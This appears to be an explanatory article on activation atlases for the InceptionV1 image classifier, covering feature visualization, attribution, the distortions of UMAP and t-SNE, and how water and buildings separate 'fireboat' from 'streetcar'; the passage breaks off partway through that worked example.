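# Activation atlases and the discovery of exploitable correlations in image classifiers

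## How an image classifier represents a picture, and how researchers viewed it before 2019

An activation atlas is a large grid of small synthetic pictures that maps what one layer of an image classifier represents. Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues introduced the method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They used it to see which evidence a classifier relies on for a given class, then caused the classifier to misclassify a photograph by pasting an ordinary picture into it, such as one of a baseball. The work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks through what happens inside them. It combines techniques that already existed in 2018, and the cases it found are hard to understand without knowing those techniques.

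### From a photograph to 1,000 scores

The classifier behind the atlases is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for that year's ImageNet challenge and won. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. The challenge supplies about 1.2 million photos for training and uses 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". The winning entry combined predictions from seven networks and 144 crops of each photo, and its top five guesses missed the right class 6.67% of the time. With one network and one crop, they missed it 10.07% of the time, which is the fairer figure here because an atlas describes a single network.

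Training adjusts the network's weights until its labels match the ones people gave. This procedure does not distinguish features that make a label correct from features that merely tend to accompany them. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and a feature that holds in the training data even though the feature does not make the label correct. For example, someone who learns what a taxi is in a town where every taxi is yellow and hardly any other car is could identify taxis there very reliably by color. This method would fail on a neighbor's yellow hatchback and in a town with black taxis, because a taxi is a car that carries passengers for a fare, whatever its color. Further testing in the first town would rarely expose the mistake. Similarly, a high score on photos from the same source as the training set is weak evidence of which features a classifier relies on.

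InceptionV1 receives a photo of a dog and a cat together as 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The photo then passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from a small patch of the previous layer's output. The activation is zero if the neuron does not respond and positive if it does. The network runs the same neurons at every position in the image, so a layer's output is a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and a third for the neurons.

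Nine of these layers matter for the atlases, and their names run from mixed3a to mixed5b. As the photo moves through them the grid of positions gets coarser and the description of each position gets longer:

| Layer | Positions | Neurons (numbers per position) |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

The list of numbers at one position is called an activation vector. At mixed4c, the photo of the dog and the cat produces 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each. One might represent a patch of the dog's ear, and another a patch of carpet.

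After mixed5b, the network averages each of the 1,024 neurons over the 49 positions, then computes a weighted sum of these averages for each of the 1,000 classes. These sums are the logits. Finally, the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. One can read a logit as the evidence for a class, and the probability as how that evidence compares with the evidence for all the others. With only two classes and logits of 6 and 4, the first class gets a probability of 88%. If the second logit drops to 2, the first class rises to 98%, although the evidence for it has not changed. So a change to a photo can flip the label by adding evidence for a wrong class or just by removing evidence for the right one.

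### Drawing an activation vector

A list of 512 numbers without units means nothing to a person. Feature visualization turns it into a picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would change a chosen activation, shift every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeat. The target can be one neuron or one class logit. It can also be a whole activation vector, in which case the procedure searches for an image whose own activations point the same way. (Without extra constraints the result is mostly high-frequency noise, so every published picture owes something to the constraints its makers chose.)

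Optimization mostly adds what raises a neuron's activation, whereas dataset photos that make the neuron fire, though simpler to obtain, also contain everything that usually accompanies the trigger. This is the main argument for synthetic pictures, and it is directly relevant to spurious correlations. A single synthetic picture can still mislead. For one neuron in mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first obtained an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. Photos from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color close to dog fur. Another neuron, in mixed4e, responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Neurons like that one led them to doubt that the single neuron is the right unit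 for understanding a network.

An alternative is to draw combinations of neurons that actually activate together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) did this for whole photos by making one picture for each activation vector and placing it at the position the vector came from. The result is an activation grid. The accompanying notebook, *Activation Grids*, has code that does this for the dog and the cat at layer mixed4d, with 196 small pictures. If the code draws each picture independently, some dog snouts may face left and others right, so a second version lets pictures of similar vectors share some of their parameters. Some of a grid's visual smoothness therefore comes from the drawing method and not from the network.

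### Attribution

An activation grid shows which features are present in a photo, but not how much any of them matters for the label. For that, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated the attribution of an activation vector to a class, and Carter and colleagues took over the same formula. Write $h$ for the activation vector at one position. Its attribution to class $c$ is the vector multiplied by the gradient of the class logit:

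$$h \cdot \nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c = \sum_i h_i \,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_c}{\partial h_i}$$

The calculation multiplies how strongly each neuron fires by how fast the logit rises when that neuron fires a little more, then adds up the products. Here is an invented layer with three neurons.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador retriever" | Product | Gradient for "tabby" | Product |
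|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Fur | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wheel | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Attribution | | | **2.2** | | **−0.4** |

This position supports "Labrador retriever" and counts slightly against "tabby". The wheel neuron has the largest gradients in the table but contributes nothing, because its activation is zero. In the real network, each vector at mixed4c has 512 such products for each of the 1,000 classes.

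The attribution is exact at mixed5b because only an average over 49 positions and a weighted sum come after that layer. The gradient for a neuron is therefore its weight divided by 49, whatever the photo, and the attributions of all 49 positions add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Earlier in the network, the formula is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function. Suppose a logit is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The logit is 6, but the gradients are 3 and 2, so the formula credits each neuron with 6, and the total of 12 is twice the real score. There is also no obviously right way to divide the credit, because whichever neuron activates first adds nothing by itself, and the other then adds all 6.

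Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues knew of this problem, and of research suggesting that many attribution methods are unreliable. They replied that, in their experience, attribution between high-level features and the output had been much more consistent than attribution to pixels. That is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Carter and colleagues add that average attributions at early layers are so small that the top classes are fairly arbitrary. An attribution at a middle layer is best treated as a prediction, which researchers can check by changing the photo and reading the logits again.

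### Placing many vectors on a plane

Vectors with 512 dimensions cannot be plotted directly on a page, so comparing those from many photos requires arranging them in two dimensions. The two dominant methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place each vector on a plane so that similar vectors tend to lie close together.

t-SNE first converts distances into neighbor probabilities. Around each point it uses a bell curve whose width adapts to the local density, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors, a setting that goes by the name of perplexity. It then moves the points around on the plane until the neighbor probabilities there match the original ones as well as possible. UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced, also rescales distance around each point, using the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. The practical difference is mostly one of degree.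 In their review, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, describe both methods as a balance between attraction among neighbors and repulsion among all points. UMAP has the stronger attraction, and so produces tighter clumps.

This treatment preserves near neighbors fairly well but not large distances. When De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved local structure best, while two older methods that aim to keep overall variance or all pairwise distances preserved global structure best. On 23,800 cells from mouse cortex, t-SNE and UMAP both showed around a dozen separate cell families, but neither showed how those families group into the three major classes, although McInnes and colleagues had written that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE.

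*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows how easy these distortions are to produce. t-SNE drew two clusters at about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. In a test with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another, but low perplexity settings made all three look equidistant. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions seemed to form dramatic clusters.

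Better settings would fix only some of this. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the possible t-SNE plots. If squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes them 101 and 109, so points in different clusters are less than 4% farther apart than points in the same cluster, yet the plot is the same. The order of the neighbors also stays the same, which is why a plot is a much safer guide to which points are near each other than to how distinct the groups are. But *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that, for sparse data with clear clusters, keeping neighbors distinct from non-neighbors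 typically takes a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Two dimensions are therefore not enough for a large dataset of this kind, and some true neighbors will end up apart.

In a map of activations, two adjacent pictures probably stand for similar vectors, but a wide gap between two regions, or the large area of one, may mean nothing. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses that a separate test should then confirm, and it seems right to treat an atlas the same way.

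### The views available in 2018

Researchers had already made maps of this kind from a network's activations. In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy (2014) took 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, recorded the 4,096 numbers that a late layer of a convolutional network produced for each one (the photo's "code"), and used t-SNE to arrange the photos on a plane. One version of the map shows where this arrangement is distorted, with a bright red seam between adjacent photos whose codes are far apart.

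This map gives a global view, but it shows only photos. If two pictures of dogs on sofas sit side by side, the map doesn't show whether fur, upholstery or indoor lighting brought them together. A viewer will naturally assume it was the dogs, but someone looking for spurious correlations needs to check that assumption.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) visualized the different kinds of image that a single neuron responds to. Ordinary feature visualization tends to give one picture per neuron, which is often a jumble when the neuron responds to several kinds of image. For the "bell pepper" output of a network similar to AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, they took the roughly 1,300 training photos of that class, laid out their activations with t-SNE, and divided the layout into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 photos nearest the center of each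 cluster and started optimization from that blurry average instead of random noise. The results included a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

Some results were less tidy but more informative about the training data. The images for "grocery store" split into rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the storefront seen from the parking lot. All had been optimized for "grocery store", but the network assigned higher confidence to "custard apple" or "fig" for some of the produce images. The images for "bow tie" included both people and cats wearing bow ties. One neuron in a hidden layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether it represented a concept like "underwater" or whether their clusters were just impure.

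Unlike Karpathy's map, the method shows features rather than photos. But it visualizes one neuron at a time, and researchers must choose how many pictures to make for each. Ten pictures for every neuron in mixed4c would total 5,120, and they still would not show which neurons fire together. Carter and colleagues compare this to studying English through its 26 letters, when one would learn much more from seeing the words they commonly form.

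An activation grid shows what the network detects in each part of a photo, but it covers only one photo. A million photos at mixed4c would give 196 million small pictures in no useful order, too many for anyone to search for the handful that explain why a classifier confuses two classes. In 2018, researchers still had no view that covered many photos, as Karpathy's map did, and also showed what the network detected in them. Carter and colleagues created one by keeping the map's layout and replacing the photos with feature visualizations of averaged activation vectors.

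## One million activations turned into a map of a layer

Carter and colleagues' main example is an atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1. To make it, they collected activation vectors from a million photos, arranged the vectors on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and drew a picture of each average. Most criticisms of atlases concern information lost at one of these steps. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook with code for a smaller version of the atlas, gives the exact settings.

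### Collecting the vectors

Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photos through the network and kept one activation vector from a random position in each, avoiding the edges because of boundary effects. For mixed4c, the result is a million lists of 512 numbers. Taking only one vector per photo keeps overlapping patches of the same scene from filling the sample with near duplicates.

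The atlas can only show what this sample contains. Carter and colleagues used training photos because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize, and they note that other questions would require sampling from a different distribution. They also suggest making an atlas from an unfamiliar photo collection to summarize its contents. They generally used a million vectors but found that 100,000 were often enough, and the notebook uses 100,000.

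That is probably right for common features, but a sample like this can easily miss a rare one. Suppose a logo appears in 10% of the training photos of some class and covers 4 of the 196 positions at mixed4c. A million photos include about 1,000 from that class, so about 100 have the logo, and each of those has a 2% chance of contributing a vector from it. A sample of a million vectors would therefore include about two from the logo, and a sample of 100,000 would include 0.2 on average. Even if two were included, they would be averaged with so many other vectors in their cell that the logo wouldn't be visible. An atlas restricted to vectors that matter for one class would reduce this dilution. The classifier could rely heavily on the logo and the atlas would almost certainly not show it, so the absence of suspicious features from an atlas is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use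 any.

### Arranging them on a plane

UMAP then assigns each vector a place on the plane. The notebook compares vectors by the angle between them (cosine similarity) and ignores their lengths, so a faint and a strong response to the same fur texture count as the same. It considers 20 neighbors for each vector and sets the minimum distance between points to 0.01, which allows dense clumps. t-SNE, with a perplexity of 50, is available in the code as an alternative.

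A few stray points would stretch the map, so the code puts a frame around the layout. On each axis, the frame runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile, plus a margin of 10% of that range on each side. The code moves every point outside the frame onto the border, where it still counts toward the average of its cell, although a comment in the code describes this step as removing outliers. Pictures along the edge of the map may therefore combine vectors that have little in common.

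The layout matters a lot because it determines which vectors get averaged together. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be very sensitive to the settings, and that UMAP and t-SNE could produce different maps. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest how large such problems are, though on other kinds of data.

Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbors remain among its ten nearest on a two-dimensional map. The score corrects for chance, so a random map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The best of seven maps of a million text passages, each represented by a vector, scored 0.309. The best map of 1.38 million cell nuclei scored 0.117. A refinement of t-SNE beat UMAP in both comparisons. If activations behave similarly, most of a vector's nearest neighbors in an atlas are not among its nearest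 neighbors in the layer.

I would not conclude from this that the cells are meaningless, because a cell may hold thousands of vectors, and replacing a vector's tenth-nearest neighbor with its three-hundredth hardly changes the cell's average. Putting very dissimilar vectors in the same cell is more damaging. A score called trustworthiness roughly measures this by penalizing points that are close on the map but not in the data. Another score, continuity, penalizes the reverse. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on both.

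UMAP can also exaggerate separations. *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP put handwritten 4s and 7s far from 1s, although both are easy to confuse with 1s. In an atlas, this kind of error could hide a connection between two regions from someone looking for features that two classes share.

UMAP may not produce the same map twice. It moves points step by step from a starting arrangement, and de Bodt and colleagues note that different starting arrangements can lead to different final ones. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) compared repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets and found that the variation between runs differed widely among them. The map also depends on the sample. When *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* resampled a dataset, distances varied substantially more on the UMAP maps than on the t-SNE maps,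 even though their average trustworthiness was similar. The atlas notebook sets no random seed for UMAP, so running it again can give a different layout. An easy precaution would be to make several layouts from different samples and rely only on groupings that recur.

### A map without the projection

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, object that an atlas computes its averages after the projection, so any distortion of neighborhoods can introduce errors into them. Their alternative groups the vectors in the original high-dimensional space. It's based on the mapper graph, a tool from topological data analysis, and works as follows:

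- Take 300,000 activation vectors from a layer of InceptionV1, one random position per photo, and compute the length of each vector.
- Divide the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals.
- Within each interval, find clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers.
- Draw each cluster as a node, and connect two nodes if their clusters have vectors in common, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

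Feature visualization then produces images of each cluster's average vector and of individual vectors in the cluster. The interface also shows photos from the cluster's most common classes.

One node at mixed4c contains 381 vectors, and its top classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Two branches leave this node. The pictures along one resemble animal legs, and most of the photos show dogs and horses. The pictures along the other resemble distorted human faces. Photos of rugby players contain both legs and faces, which helps explain the odd mixture of classes at the node. When Rathore and colleagues marked the vectors from these branches on UMAP and t-SNE maps, using the neighbor and perplexity settings from the atlas code, the points were scattered all over both maps. To check that the branching was real, they took about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding part of the layer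 and projected them with principal component analysis, a linear method. The vectors from the two branches formed clusters separable from their surroundings.

This is decent evidence that an atlas can lose a grouping that exists in the layer, but one chosen example is weak evidence of how often this happens. Some disagreement is also likely even without distortion, because the methods measure similarity differently. Mapper graphs slice the data by vector length, whereas the cosine setting in the atlas notebook ignores length. Mapper graphs also depend on settings such as the overlap between intervals and the distance at which DBSCAN joins points. Rathore and colleagues warn that users might adjust these until they see what they want, and leave open how stable the graphs are when the sample changes.

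### Averaging the vectors in a cell

The next step in making an atlas is to lay a grid over the plane. Distill, the online journal that published the method, hosts an interactive version with five grid sizes. If a million vectors were spread evenly, each cell would contain the following number:

| Grid | Cells | Vectors per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 625 |
| 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 156 |
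| 160 × 160 | 25,600 | 39 |
| 320 × 320 | 102,400 | 10 |

In practice the vectors clump, so some cells are empty and others hold many more. The notebook uses the coarsest grid and leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank.

Carter and colleagues compare choosing a grid size to choosing the bin size in a histogram. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and the wrong size can hide important features in the averages. In some of their maps, zooming in divides each cell into smaller ones, each with its own average.

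Averaging can also produce a combination of features that none of the photos had. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one for sand and one for water, and a cell might contain two vectors, (4, 0) from a photo of a desert and (0, 4) from a photo of a lake. Their average is (2, 2), and a picture of it would show sand and water together. A cell with two copies of (2, 2) from photos of beaches would get the same picture. A viewer can't tell these cells apart from the picture alone, which matters a great deal when checking whether a classifier has learned a particular combination. A finer grid can separate the deserts from the lakes if UMAP has placed them in slightly different spots. Otherwise one has to look at the individual vectors or the photos behind them.

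Carter and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering algorithms, which could reduce these problems, but found the resulting pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They tested k-means, a spherical variant of it, and DBSCAN. k-means divides vectors into a chosen number of groups and represents each by its average, or centroid. They point out that these centroids are by definition close to clusters of real activations, while the averages of grid cells may not be. But grid cells keep their places when a viewer zooms in, which makes the map browsable. They describe this tradeoff as an open problem.

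The argument about zooming seems good to me. The one about appearance is weaker, because a picture of a more representative average could well look messier. It would have been useful to compare how similar the vectors are within a cell and within a k-means cluster of the same size.

Even with perfect groups, a list of averages can't show how features combine. A layer with 512 neurons can represent an enormous number of combinations, and the atlas shows only those that occur in the sample. If one group of neurons represents stripes and another represents chairs, the map might show striped fabric and plain chairs in separate places but not how the layer would respond to a striped chair. Carter and colleagues say that atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure" and so don't help much in thinking about new combinations. They suspected that matrix factorization, which breaks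 a table of activations down into recurring parts, might recover some of that structure, but they hadn't worked out a method.

### Drawing the averages

Each average now needs a picture. Write $v$ for the average of a cell, and $h$ for the activation vector that an image under construction produces at one position (the notebook uses the center of the layer). The usual way to visualize a direction is to search for an image that maximizes the dot product $h \cdot v$. Carter and colleagues multiply this by a power of the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

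$$(h \cdot v)\,\cos^n(h, v) = \frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^n}$$

The notebook uses $n = 4$. To see what the extra factor does, take $v = (2, 2)$ and two candidate images. One produces $h = (8, 0)$ and the other $h = (3, 3)$.

| $h$ | Dot product | Cosine | Cosine to the 4th power | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 16 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

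The plain dot product is higher for (8, 0), an image that activates one neuron strongly and the other not at all, than for (3, 3), which has the same mix of activations as $v$. The weighted objective reverses this ranking. Without the extra factor, an easily activated neuron could dominate the image produced for any average it contributes to.

The weighted objective makes a picture match the average more closely, which helps only if the average is representative. When (2, 2) is the average of activations from photos of a desert and a lake, an image that activates only one of the two neurons would be closer to the photos, but the objective pushes the picture toward a combination that none of them contained.

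The code sets a floor of 0.1 on the cosine term, presumably to stop the optimization from stalling at the start, when the image is random noise and has little in common with $v$. The notebook's version also omits the length of $v$ and averages the products instead of summing them. For a given cell, this only rescales the score and changes when the floor applies. During the 512 optimization steps, the code repeatedly shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly, which favors patterns that survive such changes.

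The objective rewards longer vectors without limit, so the pictures tend to exaggerate. In the example, (300, 300) would score 1,200. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases for a vision transformer that classifies images of tissue. They instead minimized the squared distance between $h$ and $v$, which in the example is 40 for (8, 0), 2 for (3, 3) and 0 for (2, 2). This objective is meant to reproduce the strength of the average as well as its direction.

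The other unusual ingredient is whitening. Some neurons in a layer fire strongly for almost everything, and many tend to fire together. To correct for this, the notebook computes the matrix

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

from all $N$ activation vectors and replaces $v$ with $Sv$. Suppose the average squared activation is 100 for neuron A and 1 for neuron B, and ignore any correlation between them. A cell with an average of (10, 2) is unremarkable in A, since 10 is typical for that neuron, but B fires at twice its typical strength. $S$ multiplies the first number by 0.01 and leaves the second alone, so $Sv$ is (0.1, 2). Before whitening, the picture would mostly have been about A. Now it is almost entirely about B.

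Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures, but wrote that they didn't yet fully understand why. The example suggests that whitening helps partly because it emphasizes what is distinctive about a cell. As a result, an icon in the atlas isn't quite a picture of the cell's average activation. In the notebook's version, the target direction is $Sv$, and anything common to most of the layer's activations will be faint or missing in the icon.

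### Labeling the cells

Each cell is also labeled with the class it most supports. Carter and colleagues computed each sampled vector's attribution to all 1,000 classes within the photo it came from, then averaged these attributions over the cell and took the top class. Max pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest activation in a small area, made the gradients in this calculation noisy, so they replaced it with a smoother approximation.

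Averaging removes the context. If a patch of grass raises the logit for some class by 2 in half of the photos and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average attribution is zero, although it matters in every photo. A label also shows only the top class out of 1,000, and the second may be nearly as strong. Carter and colleagues warn that the labels in some areas of mixed4c "can be somewhat chaotic".

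Gustav and colleagues checked labels of this kind by assigning classes to atlas cells by average attribution and having four pathologists label the same pictures. With nine types of tissue, the attribution labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other, but agreement was much poorer for fine distinctions between cancers. The network and images were very different from those of the original atlas, so I take this as moderate support for labeling cells by attribution, not as validation of the labels at mixed4c.

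### A tour of mixed4c

The pictures at the top left of the map look like animal heads. They differ somewhat by type of animal, but mostly show generic mammal parts such as eyes, fur and noses. The pictures farther down show fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground. Below the feet, the pictures show only ground and floors, with labels like "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant".

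Sandy and rocky ground gives way to beaches and then open water. Many of the labels here are animals, including "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", though the pictures contain no animals. Lakes and oceans are not really distinct at this layer, so the hippopotamus labels mix with those for sea creatures. Carter and colleagues found it reassuring that the activations for the class "seashore" are also used for "starfish" and "sea lion".

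This is a reassuring sign that the network reuses its features sensibly, but it also means that water alone counts as evidence for a starfish. The classifier might therefore miss a starfish on a kitchen table or wrongly detect one in an empty stretch of sea. The map makes such dependence on backgrounds easy to notice, which is arguably its main advantage over a list of the classifier's errors.

The other side of the map shows many variations of text, which are useful for recognizing "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". People appear above the text. Few ImageNet classes are specifically for people, but many photos include them, and the labels in this region name things people use ("hammer", "flute"), wear ("bow tie", "maillot") or do ("basketball"). The people in the pictures have rather uniform skin color, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photos. Round foods and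 fruit appear back toward the left, organized mostly by color, with labels such as "lemon", "orange" and "fig".

Some changes across the map are gradual. One path seems to follow the number and size of the fruits in the frame, another leads from a single person to a crowd, and a third goes from sharp to blurry foliage. Carter and colleagues speculate that blur could help the network judge the size of an object, because close-ups of small insects tend to have blurrier backgrounds than photos of monkeys. They also caution that they drew these paths after making the map, and that a path that is smooth on the map may not be smooth in the layer's 512 dimensions. I consider the blur hypothesis an interesting guess, which one could test by blurring the background of a photo and checking whether the logits for insects rise.

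### From layer to layer

Atlases of other layers show how this organization develops. Mixed4a has a vague region of mammal-like textures. By mixed4b, animals and people have separated, and at mixed4c the regions have split further into what Carter and colleagues call "peninsulas". Individual features also become more specific. For the class "cabbage", the pictures at mixed3b are mostly texture. In Google's announcement of the method, Carter describes the pictures at mixed4c as leaves that could belong to any plant, while those at mixed5b have leaves curved into rounded balls.

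New features also seem to form from combinations of old ones. At mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate cells, both with strong attribution to "sandbar", while at mixed5b a single cell shows them together. Carter and colleagues interpret this as two concepts fusing into one activation.

The same picture could have less interesting explanations. The cell might average some vectors for sand with others for water, as in the desert and lake example. Or a vector at mixed5b might cover more of the scene. That layer has only 49 positions, each of which draws on a large part of the photo, so a single position on a beach would often include the water's edge even if the network had learned nothing specific about sandbars. I think the second explanation is compatible with theirs, since a vector that represents both sand and water is a kind of fusion. Showing that the "sandbar" classification depends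 on the combination would require comparing the "sandbar" logit for photos with only sand, only water, and both.

Following a feature across layers is laborious because each layer's map has its own layout, and similar features appear in unrelated places. Each atlas also takes between several minutes and several hours to compute.

In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) criticize atlases for ignoring the connections between layers, relying on random samples, and requiring too much computation. For each class, their system goes through all the training photos, counts which neurons fire most strongly and which neurons in the previous layer influence them most, and extracts the most important part of the resulting graph. For "tench", a fish, the early layers of this graph contain detectors for fingers, hands and people. Fish features first appear at mixed4d, and they cover only the body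 and scales. Most of the training photos show a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a venomous fish that people rarely hold, has no detectors for people. Summit also maps the 1,000 classes at each layer, starting each layout from the previous layer's so that positions are comparable across layers. It is less clear that Summit requires less computation than an atlas, since processing all classes took up to 24 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Its nodes are also single neurons, so it loses the main benefit of an atlas, which is showing the combinations in which neurons fire.

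### Comparing networks

Carter and colleagues considered atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their models, in part because it's hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. This would also limit their use against spurious correlations, since someone who retrains a classifier to ignore a background would want to see whether the part of the atlas showing that background has changed.

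*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) used activation atlases to compare a narrow and a wide network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The last hidden layer had 20 neurons in the narrow network and 2,048 in the wide one, and both networks reached 99.0% accuracy. The atlases of that layer, each on a 15 × 15 grid, both had a cluster for each digit, but the wide network's also had smaller groups within the clusters, such as 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop, and 7s with a crossbar. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes, the wide network's atlas separated cars by color and horses by the direction they faced, while the narrow network's did not. Accuracy was again about the same, at 82% for the wide network and 83% for the narrow one.

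They also made an atlas of an untrained network, which had no clusters and no interpretable pictures. This is a valuable control for the method in general, because the optimization has so many constraints that it might seem able to produce recognizable objects from anything. At least in this small network, recognizable pictures required training. In the wide networks, pictures of individual neurons were uninterpretable even though the atlas pictures were clear, which supports drawing combinations of neurons.

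The small groups could still have been an artifact of UMAP, which tends to produce tight clumps. Gilboa and Gur-Ari therefore also tested, without a map, the broader idea that wide networks retain more information about their inputs. They trained networks to detect how far a digit had been shifted sideways, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer to identify the digit. Width hardly affected accuracy on the original task, but wider networks were considerably more accurate on the new one. Accuracy on the new task improved fastest below a width of 784, the number of pixels in the image, so the effect is probably partly due to narrow layers acting as a bottleneck. A similar experiment with photos of fish, flowers and aquatic mammals gave a similar result. These tests suggest that the atlases showed a real difference between narrow and wide networks, though they don't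 confirm any particular group on the map.

The comparison was easier than most because the networks differed in width by a factor of 32 on CIFAR-10 and about 100 on MNIST, there were only ten classes, and the conclusion depended on whether groups existed, not where they were. The comparison also shows that finding a spurious feature in an atlas establishes only that the layer represents it. For example, the color of a car is present in the wide network's last hidden layer, but the network doesn't need it to recognize a car and may not use it.

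More recent maps make comparison easier by describing every network in the same terms. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes the 50 images that most activate each neuron and represents them with a version of CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. It then arranges the neurons with UMAP, groups them with k-means, and labels each group with the two closest concepts. The maps of three variants of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, all had groups for plants, animals, vehicles and textures, but differed in structure. Because the labels come from one shared model, a group in one network can be matched to a group in another even if they are in different places on their maps. However, the labels also depend on the example images and on what CLIP represents in them, so they have some of the same ambiguity as Karpathy's map of photos.

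## Fireboat and streetcar: water, cranes and windows as evidence

The full atlas of a layer shows features for all 1,000 classes at once, which makes it hard to see how the network recognizes any one class. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues therefore filter the atlas by class. Their example is "fireboat", the ImageNet class for boats that fight fires by spraying water.

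### Filtering the map

The filter changes only the opacity of each picture, according to how much its cell contributes to the "fireboat" logit. Cells that contribute a lot remain clearly visible, while cells that contribute very little or count against the class become completely transparent. Since the pictures stay in place, a viewer can filter the map for another class and compare the same locations.

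These contributions are exact at mixed5b but only a linear approximation at mixed4d, so a bright picture there means that, by this estimate, the feature supported "fireboat" on average in the photos where it occurred.

The filter also hides evidence against a class. If buildings lower the "fireboat" logit, the filtered map looks the same as it would if they had no effect on the logit. The interactive version can show negative contributions, but Carter and colleagues ignored these in their discussion.

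### Evidence that two classes share

Mixed5b comes right before the output, so one would expect its features to correspond closely to the final classes. The filtered map of mixed4d instead shows separate clusters of windows, cranes and water, which later layers could combine to recognize a fireboat.

The windows strongly support "fireboat", but they support "streetcar" even more. To see what separates the two classes, Carter and colleagues filtered the same map for "streetcar" and compared the three areas that stood out for fireboats and another that stood out for streetcars. After also looking at a few photos, they concluded that water and buildings in the background are an easy way to tell the classes apart.

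It may seem odd for a network to use evidence that favors the wrong class. A small sum with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose that each feature adds the following to the two logits:

| Feature | "Fireboat" | "Streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | 3 |
| Crane | 1.5 | 0 |
| Water | 2.5 | −1 |
| Buildings | −0.5 | 2 |

Adding up the features in five imaginary photos gives:

| Photo | Features | "Fireboat" | "Streetcar" |
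|---|---|---|---|
| Fireboat on a river | Windows, crane, water | **6** | 2 |
| Streetcar in a street | Windows, buildings | 1.5 | **5** |
| Fireboat on a plain background | Windows, crane | **3.5** | 3 |
| Fireboat in front of buildings | Windows, crane, buildings | 3 | **5** |
| Streetcar beside a harbor | Windows, water | **4.5** | 2 |

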